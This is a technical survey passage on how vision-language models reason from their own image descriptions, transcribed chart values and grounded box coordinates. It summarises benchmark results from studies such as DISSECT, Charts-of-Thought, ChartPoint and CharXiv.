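Captions did best when an overview was enough, and scene graphs did best on questions about relative position. Edited images did best on small attributes, which is consistent with the tools' ability to enlarge or mark the relevant area. Generated images did best on commonsense tasks and CoMT, but they can reduce accuracy when the answer depends on exact details of the original image. They lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy on V* attributes from 68.70% to 51.30%, presumably because a redrawn object, such as an umbrella, may not keep its original colour. Edited and generated images also rely on outside models, so their gains don't come only from the vision-language model's own reasoning.

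The baseline probably makes all these gains look larger than they would be in ordinary use. Its prompt told models to think step by step but to "try to avoid any visual descriptions during the process". An ordinary chain of thought about a picture would mention what is in it, as even the background-knowledge chain about the candles did. The second pass in the other conditions had a similar instruction, so the comparison fairly measures the effect of having a description against having none. Captions raised GPT-4o's average by 4.8 points over this baseline, but the comparison doesn't show the gain over a plain step-by-step prompt, which could be much smaller.

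### DISSECT: answering from the model's own description

In *DISSECT*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use everything they can describe. They collected 7,000 chemistry and 5,000 biology questions from Indian school materials for grades 9 to 12, and removed those that annotators judged answerable without the image. They report testing 18 models, but their results list only 17. Three are closed (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4), and 14 are open, with 0.5 to 78 billion parameters.

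Each model answered every question with five kinds of input. Two of the models scored as follows:

| Input | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chemistry | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, biology | GPT-5, chemistry | GPT-5, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and question | 49.5% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 78.3% |
| Question only | 18.4% | 39.6% | 24.3% | 51.2% |
| Question printed inside the image | 40.7% | 50.6% | 62.4% | 71.1% |
| Image and question with expert notes | 63.1% | 68.4% | 79.1% | 84.2% |
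| Question with the model's own description | 57.2% | 63.7% | 72.0% | 78.9% |

For the last of these, the model first received the image and the question, with instructions to describe everything but not to answer. The description was to cover layout, structures, labels, arrows, colours, numbers and spatial relationships. In the second pass, the same model received only its description and the question.

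Kukreja and colleagues call the resulting change in accuracy the integration gap:

integration gap = accuracy from own description − accuracy from image

Describing the image before answering raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's chemistry accuracy by 7.7 points, from 49.5% to 57.2%. Out of 7,000 questions, that is about 4,004 correct answers instead of 3,465. The same model wrote the description from the same image, so it had evidently extracted enough information to answer at least 539 more questions than it got right directly, unless some of the extra answers were lucky guesses.

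All 14 open models gained in both subjects, by 5.6 to 10.5 points in chemistry and 3.7 to 8.6 in biology. The closed models gained at most 0.8 points. Among open models, the gain was larger on questions that needed several steps of analysis (9.8 points) than on simple recall (5.1). It was also larger for molecular structures (9.4) than for anatomical illustrations (4.2).

The chemistry questions test vision better than the biology questions. Without the image, models kept on average 37% of their normal accuracy in chemistry but 68% in biology. GPT-5 answered more than half of the biology questions correctly from the text alone, despite an effort to remove questions that could be answered this way. For instance, a model that has learned the textbook answer doesn't need a diagram to identify which heart chamber receives blood from the body.

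The scores with expert notes are a slightly too high estimate of what a model could achieve with perfect perception, because the notes can include more than the image shows. In one biology example, they state that a surge of luteinising hormone triggers ovulation, which answers part of the question but is not shown in the diagram.

#### Two controls

The direct prompt allowed only a short answer, while the two-pass method let the model write at length. To check whether the extra writing explained the gain, Kukreja and colleagues ran a chain-of-thought prompt with the image in chemistry. In another control, they kept the two passes but gave the model the image in both:

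| Model | Image, direct | Image, step by step | Description and image | Description only | Residual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 28.4% | 29.4% | 28.9% | 38.9% | +9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.5% | 51.3% | 50.5% | 57.2% | +5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.8% | 65.9% | 65.1% | 69.4% | +3.5 |
| InternVL3-78B | 62.4% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 68.9% | +4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 74.6% | 72.4% | 72.0% | −2.6 |
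| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.7% | 72.1% | 70.1% | 69.5% | −2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.4% | 73.8% | 71.7% | 71.2% | −2.6 |

The residual gap is the accuracy from the description alone minus the accuracy from chain-of-thought reasoning with the image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chain of thought recovered 1.8 points (23%) of the 7.7-point gap, leaving 5.9. For the three largest open models tested, the published accuracies imply that it recovered 31–38% of the gap, although the accompanying discussion gives 16–27%. By either estimate, longer reasoning explains less than half of the gain.

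In chemistry, all three closed models gained exactly 0.8 points from their own descriptions and 3.4 from the chain-of-thought prompt, leaving each with a residual gap of −2.6. One-tenth of a point is seven questions out of 7,000, and models from three different companies would normally differ by more than that. There may be an innocent explanation, but some caution is warranted until another group reproduces these figures.

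### Why would removing the image help?

In the image-kept control, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the picture as well as everything from the description-only test, yet it scored 6.7 points lower. The description and the second pass therefore cannot fully explain the gain. Something about having the image present seems to lower the score.

The model may attend too little to its own description when it also has the visual tokens, and so repeat whatever mistake it makes when answering directly. *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model writes a correct caption but reasons incorrectly because it doesn't attend to the caption enough. The paper's remedy is to place the caption at the start of a new prompt. Wu and colleagues also saw GPT-4V give wrong answers after correct descriptions. Moving the answer to a separate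 turn raised GPT-4V's text score from 75.25% to 79.50%, even though the model still had the image.

Kukreja and colleagues attribute the problem to the connection between vision and language, and name the projector as a main target for improvement. The problem is more likely in how the language model uses the visual tokens when it has to answer straight away, because the same projector passes along enough visual information for a correct answer when the model describes the image first. Their experiments measure only inputs and outputs, so they can't show which explanation is right.

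Cheng and colleagues examined attention inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, using examples from ScienceQA. Without a description, the model's attention to the image fell almost to zero after the twelfth layer, but when it had a description, it continued to attend to that description in later layers. In one example, blocking attention from the question to the description made a correct answer wrong, while blocking attention to the image had no effect. This makes it plausible that descriptions help by keeping visual information available late in the network. It fits less well with the idea that an image draws attention away from a description, since LLaVA had both and relied on the description. However, this is thin evidence from a single older model.

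The wording of the prompts might also contribute. In DISSECT, the second-pass prompt described the text description as the model's only source of visual information when the image was withheld, but instructed the model to use both when the image was included. A useful further control would keep the image but instruct the model to trust the description wherever the two seem to conflict.

#### Other tests of the same effect

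Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Caption This, Reason That*, found a similar pattern with very different pictures. They showed models sequences of simple scenes of rendered objects, each in one of four positions, and asked about the objects' categories or locations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B captioned each image in a separate conversation, and the captions either replaced the images or appeared alongside them. The prompt encouraged step-by-step reasoning in all conditions, including the baseline.

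On basic location questions, accuracy was 44.3% with only images, 54.5% with images and captions, and 73.0% with only captions. Across five groups of location tasks, replacing images with captions raised accuracy by 18.3 points on average, while adding captions to the images raised it by 7.4. Keeping the image therefore reduced the benefit of captions here too, but less than in DISSECT, where it removed nearly all of the benefit. On basic category questions, where the model was already strong, accuracy rose from 83.7% to 85.0% when captions replaced the images, but fell to 77.5% when captions were added to them.

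Other experiments show that removing the image can also lower scores. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4V's descriptions to GPT-4, which had no access to the image, and its Winoground text score was 72.25%. GPT-4V scored 79.50% with the same kind of description and the image. Awal and colleagues compared LLaVA, given the image and a question-specific caption, with a language model given only the caption. LLaVA was less accurate on GQA (41.0% against 43.0%) but more accurate on OK-VQA (48.0% against 44.7%).

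#### Why the closed models gained so little

Expert notes raised GPT-5's accuracy in chemistry from 71.2% to 79.1%, so it still had room to improve, but its own description supplied little that it wasn't already using. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that closed models may connect vision and language better, or may have trained on examples that describe the image before reasoning. These models may also do some hidden reasoning before they answer. If GPT-5 already describes the image to itself, asking for another description would add little.

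The difference between open and closed models isn't consistent across studies, however. Weng and colleagues report that GPT-4o also benefited when its own captions replaced the images. GPT-4o is older than the closed models in DISSECT, and the tasks depended heavily on location, so either difference could explain the disagreement.

A model's age does seem to matter on other tasks. Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, tested ten open models on 5,095 questions about what people in culturally varied scenes believe, feel or intend. Chain-of-thought and scene-graph prompts helped the earlier models considerably but added little for the newer ones. Models released in late 2026 may need an explicit description even less, except perhaps for the hardest diagrams.

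### What a description leaves out

The main objection to this style is that the description may omit a detail needed to answer the question. The risk is greatest when the model no longer has the image, because it must then give the same answer for any two pictures with the same description. The general caption of the candles fits both the original photograph and its mirror image, but the correct answer is "the right candle" for one and "the left candle" for the other.

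Errors in the description also lower accuracy. In the location test by Weng and colleagues, replacing Qwen2.5-VL-7B's own captions with correct ones raised accuracy from 73.0% to 99.3%. The model could evidently reason about locations in text almost perfectly, so nearly all its errors came from the captions. In DISSECT, open models scored on average 6.8 points lower in chemistry and 4.6 points lower in biology with their own descriptions than with the image and expert notes. Small errors matter more in descriptions of molecular diagrams, because describing one double bond as a single bond can change the answer.

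The usual reply is that the model can tailor its description to the question. Mitra and colleagues include the question in their scene-graph prompt for this reason, and Awal and colleagues' results with general and question-specific captions support the approach. A good description also doesn't have to be complete. Cheng and colleagues had people rate 100 examples of added text and images for faithfulness to the original image, clarity and conciseness. Faithfulness had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.15), while clarity about what the question required had a correlation above 0.8. This suggests that extra detail about the rest of the picture contributes little, though it doesn't show that false descriptions are harmless.

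Even when a model has the question, its description can be wrong or incomplete. A model asked about the colour of an umbrella may describe an umbrella that isn't there. On a problem with several steps, it may turn out halfway through that the model needs an angle or label it left out. Keeping the image available would let the model refer back to it, but the open models in DISSECT lost most of their gain in that setup. Some visual content is also hard to put into words.

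Training can target omissions directly. In Visionary-R1, the language part of the model answers the question from the caption alone. The caption gets a reward of 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and a weight α sets how much this reward counts relative to the one for the final answer. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) uses a similar test. A caption that leaves out the sizes of the jars would usually fail, but one that only states the answer, such as "the right candle will go out first", would pass, so the reward can't guarantee that the description is careful or accurate.

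Good captions can give a reasoning model much of the information it needs. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a text-only model with 8 billion parameters answered over 75% of questions in a visual reasoning dataset using captions from the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The paper still argues against replacing images with captions when training a vision-language model, because the vision encoder would receive no training signal and so could not improve.

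## Reading out text and numbers from charts and documents

Questions about charts and documents usually depend on an exact string or value, such as the date on a letter or the height of one bar. A loose description tends to omit these. For example, a model can't work out how far sales fell from "Sales fell in the summer and recovered by winter", even if that is a fair summary of the bar chart. Transcribing the values first avoids this problem.

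A model can answer some questions just by transcribing text, such as the label on a chart's vertical axis. To work out what share of the year's sales came in the last quarter, however, it has to read several values and then calculate with them.

Older models, at least, seem to have had more trouble reading charts than reasoning about them. He, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Distill Visual Chart Reasoning Ability from LLMs to MLLMs*, had GPT-4o sort the mistakes that the open model MiniCPM-V2.5 made on ChartQA. GPT-4o attributed 62% of them to misreading the chart and 36% to faulty reasoning after a correct reading. Bendeck and Stasko found that GPT-4 got 87% of one set of chart questions right when it had the underlying data, but only 31% when it had to rely on the image (cited in Das, Tarun and Mueller, *Charts-of-Thought*, 2025).

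### How one misread bar affects the answer

Suppose a bar chart shows how many umbrellas a shop sold in each quarter of a year. The axis runs from 0 to 500 with a gridline every 100, and the bars carry no numbers. The question is what share of the year's sales came in the fourth quarter. A model that transcribes would first write a table and check each value against the gridlines:

| Quarter | Umbrellas sold | Gridlines below and above the bar's top |
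|---|---|---|
| First | 360 | 300 and 400 |
| Second | 240 | 200 and 300 |
| Third | 160 | 100 and 200 |
| Fourth | 440 | 400 and 500 |

It would then add up the sales (360 + 240 + 160 + 440 = 1,200), divide (440 / 1,200 = 0.367) and answer 37%.

Suppose the model reads 260 for the third quarter. The total becomes 1,300 and the answer 34%, even though the model read the fourth bar correctly and made no arithmetic mistakes. The usual scoring rule for ChartQA accepts numbers within 5% of the reference, and this answer is about 8% too low.

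The effect of the misreading depends on the question. It doesn't change which quarter had the highest sales. But if the question is how many more umbrellas the shop sold in the fourth quarter than in the third, the model will answer 180 instead of 280, which is 36% too low. The total is also off by 100 umbrellas, but that is a much smaller fraction of the total.

The check can catch this mistake if the model looks at the bars again, because a bar that ends between the gridlines for 100 and 200 can't be worth 260. If the model only rereads its own table, 260 looks as plausible as any other number. Even looking again may not help, because the model attends to the same visual tokens that it misread the first time.

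### Charts-of-Thought: a four-step prompt

Das and colleagues turned much the same procedure into a prompt. The model must:

1. List all the numbers on both axes, then put every data point in a table with units in the column headings.
2. Sort the table from the highest value to the lowest.
3. Compare each value in the table with the chart, correct any errors, and use only the corrected data from then on.
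4. Answer the question from the table alone. If the question involves a threshold, the model compares each value with it on a separate line.

They tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Pro, all released in February 2025, using the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT). Researchers designed VLAT in 2017 to measure how well people read charts. It has 53 multiple-choice questions on 12 types of chart, and its scoring penalizes guessing.

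The models had probably seen the test during training. GPT-4.5 answered nine questions in exactly the words of the published answers. Das and colleagues therefore redrew all the charts with new data and rewrote the questions to match. On this modified test, they compared their template with a generic prompt that only told the model to pick the best answer based on the chart:

| Model | Correct answers, generic | Correct answers, template | VLAT score, generic | VLAT score, template |
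|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 34.67 | 42.00 | 23.50 | 35.67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 42.67 | 46.67 | 37.72 | 42.78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.33 | 50.33 | 39.89 | 49.44 |

The template helped all three models, but the generic prompt didn't ask for any reasoning, so some of the gain could come from thinking step by step in general. Tests that Das and colleagues ran while developing the template suggest that the table itself matters. Accuracy fell by 18% when they removed the instruction to create a table, and the instruction to check it against the chart added 14%.

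People who took the original test scored 28.82 on average. On the original charts, with the template, Claude scored 50.17 (51 of 53 questions right), GPT-4.5 scored 34.33 and Gemini scored 33.50. The older GPT-4o scored 24.89 with the template, above the 19.67 that Bendeck and Stasko measured without it but below the human average.

Das and colleagues conclude that models can surpass people when they have a suitable analytical framework. But on the modified test, Claude and Gemini scored well above the human score of 28.82 with the generic prompt too, and only GPT-4.5 needed the template to pass it. The comparison with people is loose because they saw different charts.

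The largest improvements were in tasks that depend on precise values. Claude's accuracy at retrieving a single value rose from 77% to 100%, and GPT-4.5's accuracy on bubble charts rose from 43% to 86%. But the template lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.5 and Gemini on treemaps, which show quantities as the areas of nested rectangles. Treemaps have no axes, so the first step of the prompt fits them badly. Claude got only half of the modified bar chart questions right with either prompt, which Das and colleagues found surprising and couldn't explain.

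Das and colleagues also ran Claude with the template on the 629 chart questions that Bendeck and Stasko had used. It scored 70%, compared with 31% for GPT-4 and 51% for a system built specially for such questions. The specialised system was still better at simple lookups, scoring 83% against Claude's 70% on those that didn't mention visual features such as colour. Das and colleagues didn't test Claude without the template here, so the result is little evidence of how much the template contributed. Claude's remaining errors came from confusing colours in stacked or grouped bars, misreading axes that had unusual scales or didn't start at zero, and making slips in longer calculations.

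### Training small models to transcribe

A long prompt is of little use to a model that can't follow it. Liu, Deng and Chen (2025), in *Empowering Small VLMs to Think with Dynamic Memorization and Exploration*, worked with models whose language component has at most half a billion parameters. They trained them to write chains in three labelled parts:

- **Extraction** states the values needed for the question.
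- **Calculation** combines or compares them.
- **Conclusion** gives the answer.

One of their examples asks for the sum of three survey responses in 2011. The extraction reads "Making progress = 45, Losing ground = 29, Same = 25", the calculation adds them to get 99, and the conclusion repeats the result. The original training chain for this question gave the steps (find 2011, extract the values and add them up) and the total of 99, but not the three values, so a model could learn to imitate it without reading the chart.

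Liu and colleagues extracted the values for the improved chains with DePlot, a model that converts charts to tables. A text-only language model then filled in the template using these values, the question and the reference answer.

Their training method, DyME, switches between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For each question, the small model writes several attempts. If at least one is correct, DyME uses GRPO to reinforce the better attempts, with an extra reward for chains that make good use of the chart's values. Small models often fail every attempt. GRPO alone would teach them nothing in that case, so DyME fine-tunes the model on the finished template instead.

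Accuracy on ChartQA was:

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DyME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM | 63.2% | 60.1% | 69.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, small | 61.4% | 52.9% | 67.5% |
| InternVL2, small | 71.9% | 55.7% | 74.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on chains lowered SmolVLM's accuracy to 57.7%, 12 points below its accuracy with DyME. Very little of this gap is due to the format. In a separate test with two-stage training, the fixed template raised ChartQA accuracy over free-form chains by only 0.9 points for SmolVLM and 2.0 for LLaVA-OneVision. Training on chains that included the extracted values helped more, raising SmolVLM from 60.1% to 64.3% and LLaVA-OneVision from 52.9% to 63.6%. The small models seem to benefit much more from practice in writing down the right numbers than from the template's headings.

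The chains also improved, but many remained faulty. Annotators judged 40% of SmolVLM's chains on 100 ChartQA questions valid after two-stage training, and 72% after DyME. For LLaVA-OneVision, the share rose from 31% to 68%.

### Plotting code as a transcription

A table of values leaves out colours and layout, so it can't help with a question such as how tall the tallest green bar is. The code that draws a chart contains both. For the umbrella chart, the central line might be:

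`plt.bar(["Q1", "Q2", "Q3", "Q4"], [360, 240, 160, 440], color="teal")`

He and colleagues tested whether such code can replace the image. They collected 25 complex charts, gave GPT-4o the data table, the code or the image, and asked it to write a difficult question and answer. Annotators who didn't know which input GPT-4o had received rated the results from 1 to 3. Questions written from code scored 2.60 for accuracy, compared with 1.91 for those written from images. For use of visual features, questions written from code scored 2.15, compared with 1.19 for those from tables and 2.36 for those from images.

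To build a training set called ReachQA, language models started from 33 sample programs for the plotting library Matplotlib, wrote new programs, and made some of them more complicated. Running the programs produced the charts, and the models used the code to write questions and answers with explanations. The set has 3,249 charts and about 20,000 questions, and cost about $300 to make.

Code is therefore used as an intermediate form only when making the training data. The fine-tuned model receives a chart image and reasons in text. Training on ReachQA raised ChartQA accuracy from 45.8% to 64.6% for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, from 66.9% to 71.4% for MiniCPM-V2.5, and from 73.8% to 82.4% for InternVL2-8B.

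For comparison, He and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-8B on 20,000 questions from ChartBench, a dataset that gives only final answers. The model's accuracy on difficult reasoning questions about scientific charts barely changed (from 17.2% to 17.0%), while training on ReachQA raised it to 22.5%. ReachQA's explanations may not account for the whole gain, because its charts and questions also differ from ChartBench's.

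Practice in reading charts also helped with reasoning questions. About 8,000 of the ReachQA questions ask mainly for information that the chart shows directly. Training InternVL2-8B on these alone raised its accuracy on the same scientific reasoning questions from 26.3% to 32.2%. Training on the full set raised it only slightly more, to 32.7%. This fits the finding that misreading caused most of MiniCPM's errors.

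### Charts without printed values

When a chart prints a number above each bar, a model can simply copy it. Otherwise, the model has to judge where the bar ends relative to the axis. Let y₀ and y₁ be the pixel rows of two axis marks with the values v₀ and v₁, and let y be the row where the bar ends. On an ordinary linear axis,

value = v₀ + (v₁ − v₀) × (y₀ − y) / (y₀ − y₁)

Suppose that in the umbrella chart, 0 is at pixel row 400 and 500 is at row 100, counting from the top. The third bar ends at row 304, so its value is 500 × 96 / 300 = 160. If the model places the end of the bar 12 pixels too high, less than the width of a typical image patch, it gets 180, which is 12.5% too much. The same error on the fourth bar would give 460 instead of 440, which is within the 5% margin. Short bars are therefore harder to read within that margin than tall ones.

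A model has to make a judgement equivalent to this formula, even if it doesn't write the formula out. In *ChartPoint*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2025; not the GeoSense group) argue that models often can't. They asked models that can normally locate objects to mark the place on the chart that each reasoning step referred to. The models either ignored the request or marked irrelevant places. In one example, Qwen2-VL described a sensible procedure for reading a line chart of electric car sales in Japan: find the right line, find 2021 on the axis, and read the line's height at that year. It then answered 500,000, when the value was about 250,000.

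ChartPoint trains models to give a box for each step that involves finding something on the chart. Xu and colleagues made the training data from charts for which they had the plotting code. A text-only language model used the code to write a question and a solution, then edited the code to insert an @ sign at each place mentioned in the solution, such as the top of the bar for 2018. The researchers ran the edited code and used text-recognition software to find the @ sign, whose position gave them the box. Many charts dropped out because the code failed or the software couldn't find the sign, leaving 19,200 of about 66,800. Experts approved 91 of 100 sampled cases.

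Some of the training examples use a copy of the chart with the box from an earlier step drawn on it. The model has to find the next location or give the answer from this copy. The box is meant to draw the model's attention to the right part of the chart. The full set contains about 62,000 examples.

Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned two models on existing chart data, most of it ordinary questions and answers. They then added either chains of text alone or the ChartPoint data:

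| Training | Qwen2-VL, ChartQA | Qwen2-VL, ChartBench | Qwen2.5-VL, ChartQA | Qwen2.5-VL, ChartBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 58.9% | 86.4% | 61.7% |
| Existing chart data | 83.7% | 60.4% | 86.5% | 62.7% |
| With text chains | 84.1% | 60.8% | 86.6% | 63.0% |
| With ChartPoint data | 85.3% | 62.6% | 87.7% | 66.0% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, ChartPoint gained 1.2–1.6 points on ChartQA and 2.2–3.3 on ChartBench, whose charts don't print their values. Text chains gained no more than 0.4 points on either. The boxes probably account for much of this difference, but the ChartPoint data also include pure localisation exercises, which might have helped even without boxes in the model's reasoning.

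The method also needs a model that is already good at locating things. On ChartBench, it lowered the accuracy of the older Qwen-VL by 0.3 points and raised that of ChartMoE, a specialised chart model, by 0.3 points.

Better localisation doesn't guarantee an exact reading. For a bar segment worth 62.16, the trained model answered 60, while GPT-4o answered 120 and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 110. But for a price index of 117.5, all three answered 121. That answer is within the 5% margin and would count as correct, so a fair number of the readings scored as correct on these benchmarks are approximate.

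### Checking each value in a crop

Researchers can also use boxes to filter training data. Xia, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Grounded Chain-of-Thought in Multimodal LLMs for Data-Efficient Model Adaptation*, noticed that chains written by larger models often contain misread numbers even when the answer is right. In one example, Steven has $1.28 and wants to buy two shells that cost $0.72 and $0.60. The chain misreads the prices as $1.24 and $0.16 and adds them to get $1.40. It still correctly concludes that Steven can't afford both, so a filter that checks only the final answer would keep it.

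Their method checks the numbers themselves:

1. A larger model writes a chain for each training question.
2. Software picks out the nouns and numbers in the chain, and the model being trained gives a box for each one.
3. The same model reads a crop of each box without the rest of the image. If it doesn't find the expected word or number there, the box is discarded.
4. The model trains on the boxes that pass and tries again, so it finds more correct boxes each time.
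5. The final boxes go into the chains, next to the words and numbers they belong to. After training on these, the model writes new grounded chains of its own, and up to three that pass both the box check and a check of the answer are kept for each question.

In the shell example, a crop around the price of the cone shell would show $0.72, so $1.24 would fail the check.

Xia and colleagues applied this to a 7-billion-parameter model, using only 8 to 128 training questions from each of five datasets, which cover charts, tables, receipts and financial reports. Training on grounded chains gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers in every case, although they plot the gains without giving exact figures. With ordinary fine-tuning, results on ChartQA and the table problems hardly improved as the number of examples grew.

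With 128 questions from ChartQA, accuracy rose from 10.1% before training to 20.4% with ungrounded chains and 25.2% with grounded ones. The grounded version also did better on two datasets it hadn't trained on. These are large relative gains, but 25% is far below what Qwen2-VL scored on the same benchmark with no extra training, so the method may matter less for a model that already reads charts well.

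The box check is essential to the result. On the table problems, 128 training questions gave 33.9% accuracy with the check but only 23.6% when the researchers checked just the final answers. They also examined chains for 64 ChartQA questions by hand:

| Training chains | Free of errors |
|---|---|
| Written by the larger model | 49 of 64 (77%) |
| The same chains with boxes added | 57 of 64 (89%) |
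| Written by the trained model, answer checked | 33 of 64 (52%) |
| Written by the trained model, answer and boxes checked | 162 of 192 (84%) |

The check still accepts some nonsensical chains. One chain about a pie chart gives Canada's "value" as a set of four coordinates, adds it to another set of coordinates, and arrives at the correct answer, "No". The check is also hard to apply to lines and icons, because crops of them contain no text to compare.

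### When the question only asks for reading

Text chains do little for questions that only require reading out text or numbers. In ChartPoint, they added at most 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues explain that both benchmarks depend mainly on accurate data points, and that writing more text doesn't help the model read them more accurately. Prompting gave a similar result. Asking Qwen2-VL to reason step by step instead of answering directly raised its accuracy from 72.1% to 73.8% on the ChartQA questions written by people, but only from 94.2% to 94.3% on the machine-generated ones, where there was little room for improvement.

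Charts-of-Thought made Claude much better at retrieving values, which seems to contradict this. But its prompt makes the model go back to the chart and check every entry, which an ordinary chain of thought doesn't do.

A chain of thought can be unnecessary for reading a receipt. Asked for the total on a receipt for 6.00, the larger model in the study by Xia and colleagues compared the subtotal with the grand total, concluded that there were no additional charges, and then gave the number printed next to "Grand total". For receipts too, however, training on grounded chains worked better than training on bare answers. Chains may therefore help a model learn to read an unfamiliar kind of document, even if they add nothing once it can locate the answer.

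### Where current models stand

CharXiv has become a standard test of chart understanding. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) built it from 2,323 charts in scientific papers because older benchmarks had become misleading. When they kept the charts from three of those benchmarks but wrote new questions, the accuracy of one open model, SPHINX V2, fell from 63.2% to 28.7%.

CharXiv tests reading and reasoning separately. Its descriptive questions cover basic elements such as titles, axis labels and the number of tick marks, and some have no answer because the chart lacks that element. Its reasoning questions require comparison, estimation or calculation, but no specialist knowledge. People scored 92.1% on the descriptive questions and 80.5% on the reasoning ones. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 84.5% and 47.1%, so it trailed people by much more in reasoning than in reading.

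The best models have since passed the human score for reasoning. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 89.0% without tools in October 2026, according to the benchmark tracker LLM Reference. Small models are well behind. Wizwand, another tracker, listed Qwen3-VL-8B at 47.9% in May 2026, about what GPT-4o scored two years earlier.

Some of this progress may be specific to the published questions. The AI data company Mercor maintains an extended version of CharXiv with held-out questions. Four models that score between 92% and 95% on the original, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.8-Max, score about 83% on the extension. Training may have exposed the models to the original benchmark, or the new questions may be harder. Muse Spark 1.1 has the highest score on the extension, at 86.4%.

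Specialised charts are harder still. Surge AI tests models on charts that professionals use, such as survival curves from medical trials and candlestick charts of share prices. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. Answering the questions also takes knowledge of the field, so not all the errors are misreadings. Models show a similar gap on documents, scoring far lower on DocVQA's harder successor than on the original.

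Looking at an image more often doesn't reliably close such gaps. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models 161 tasks on many kinds of scientific images, with tools for running code and inspecting the images. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol.

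## How a response is tied to regions of an image

ChartPoint's boxes mark the places on a chart that a chain of thought refers to. Grounded reasoning applies the same idea to any image, and many systems also use the coordinates after the model writes them.

### Coordinates, crops and marks

"Grounded reasoning" and "thinking with images" can refer to three different operations:

- **Writing coordinates.** The model writes a box in its chain and continues. It receives no new visual information.
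- **Feeding back a crop.** Software cuts the box out of the original image and gives it to the model as a second image. The model first produces b = M(I, p₁, q), where b is the box, and then a = M(I, crop(I, b), p₂, q).
- **Drawing on the image.** Software adds outlines, numbers or dots to the picture, and the model answers from the marked copy: a = M(draw(I, b), p, q).

Only a crop can recover details that the model lost when it resized the image. Once LLaVA-1.5 has shrunk the umbrella in the 4,000-pixel photograph to about 3 pixels, writing its coordinates or drawing a circle around it doesn't make it sharper. If software cuts a 336-pixel square out of the original, the umbrella keeps its 40 pixels and spans almost three patches.

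Marks drawn on an image give the model something to refer to, such as "object 3". But *VoCoT* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) observes that only GPT-4V could use added segmentation maps and dot grids effectively.

### Writing a location as text

A point takes two numbers (x, y), half as many as a box, and is enough to identify the object a response refers to or to count objects one by one. It doesn't show how large the object is, so a point alone isn't enough to set the size of a crop.

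A box around an object shows its size but usually includes some background. For example, a box around a closed umbrella leaning diagonally against a wall contains mostly wall. *GenSeg-R1* (2026) therefore trains a model to write a box around the object and two points inside it. A separate program, SAM 2, uses the box and points to trace the object's outline. The second point helps when the object is long or in several parts.

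The numbers can be pixel positions (absolute coordinates) or fractions of the image's width and height (scaled coordinates). In the 640 by 480 photograph of two candles, the jar on the right could have any of these boxes:

| System | Box |
|---|---|
| Pixels | [400, 240, 510, 440] |
| Scaled from 0 to 1 | [0.625, 0.500, 0.797, 0.917] |
| Scaled from 0 to 1,000 | [625, 500, 797, 917] |

Software that read the last row as pixels would put the box below the bottom edge of the picture. This mistake is easy to make because even models from the same family use different coordinate systems. Qwen2.5-VL gives coordinates in pixels, but Qwen3-VL switched to a scale of 0 to 1,000, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*.

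*Think Before You Locate* (2026) shows how much the choice of coordinate system can affect a score. The paper tests Qwen3.5 on 9,630 questions about locating things in medical images, none of which specify a coordinate system. With thinking switched off, the 9-billion-parameter model's average overlap with the correct boxes was 1.04% when the researchers read its answers as pixels, and 13.05% when they read the same answers on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The second figure is still low, so the notation explains only part of the failure. To avoid the problem, *BOP-Refer* (2026) prompts each model family for two-dimensional boxes in the format specified in that family's documentation.

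#### Which systems models can use

A model may locate an object correctly but fail to express its position in an unfamiliar coordinate system. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, Frontera Del Valle (2026) used 200 photographs to ask models which of nine grid cells contained a named object. Qwen3-VL-4B was right 68.5% of the time when the options were in English, 59.5% when they were coordinates from 0 to 999, and 20.0% when they were pixel coordinates, compared with 11.1% for random guessing.

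The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B did about as well in English, at 68.0%. It beat Qwen3-VL-4B by 39 points with pixel coordinates but trailed it by 54 points with scaled coordinates. Comparing the models in only one coordinate system would mislead readers about which is better at locating objects.

Frontera Del Valle also labelled each coordinate option with the wrong English name, to see which one Qwen3-VL-4B would follow. With scaled coordinates, it followed the coordinate 45% of the time and the name 14%. With pixel coordinates, it followed the coordinate 16% of the time and the name 25%. These were multiple-choice questions, so they don't directly measure how well a model writes its own boxes. But the results suggest that coordinates in an unfamiliar system may contribute little to a chain, even if they look precise.

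#### Digits or special tokens

*ExpVG* (Kang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) compared several formats for bounding boxes by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on the same data. Whole numbers from 0 to 100 worked best, slightly ahead of decimals and well ahead of new tokens reserved for locations. Two designs that computed the box from the model's internal vectors, instead of writing it out, did worse than all of these.

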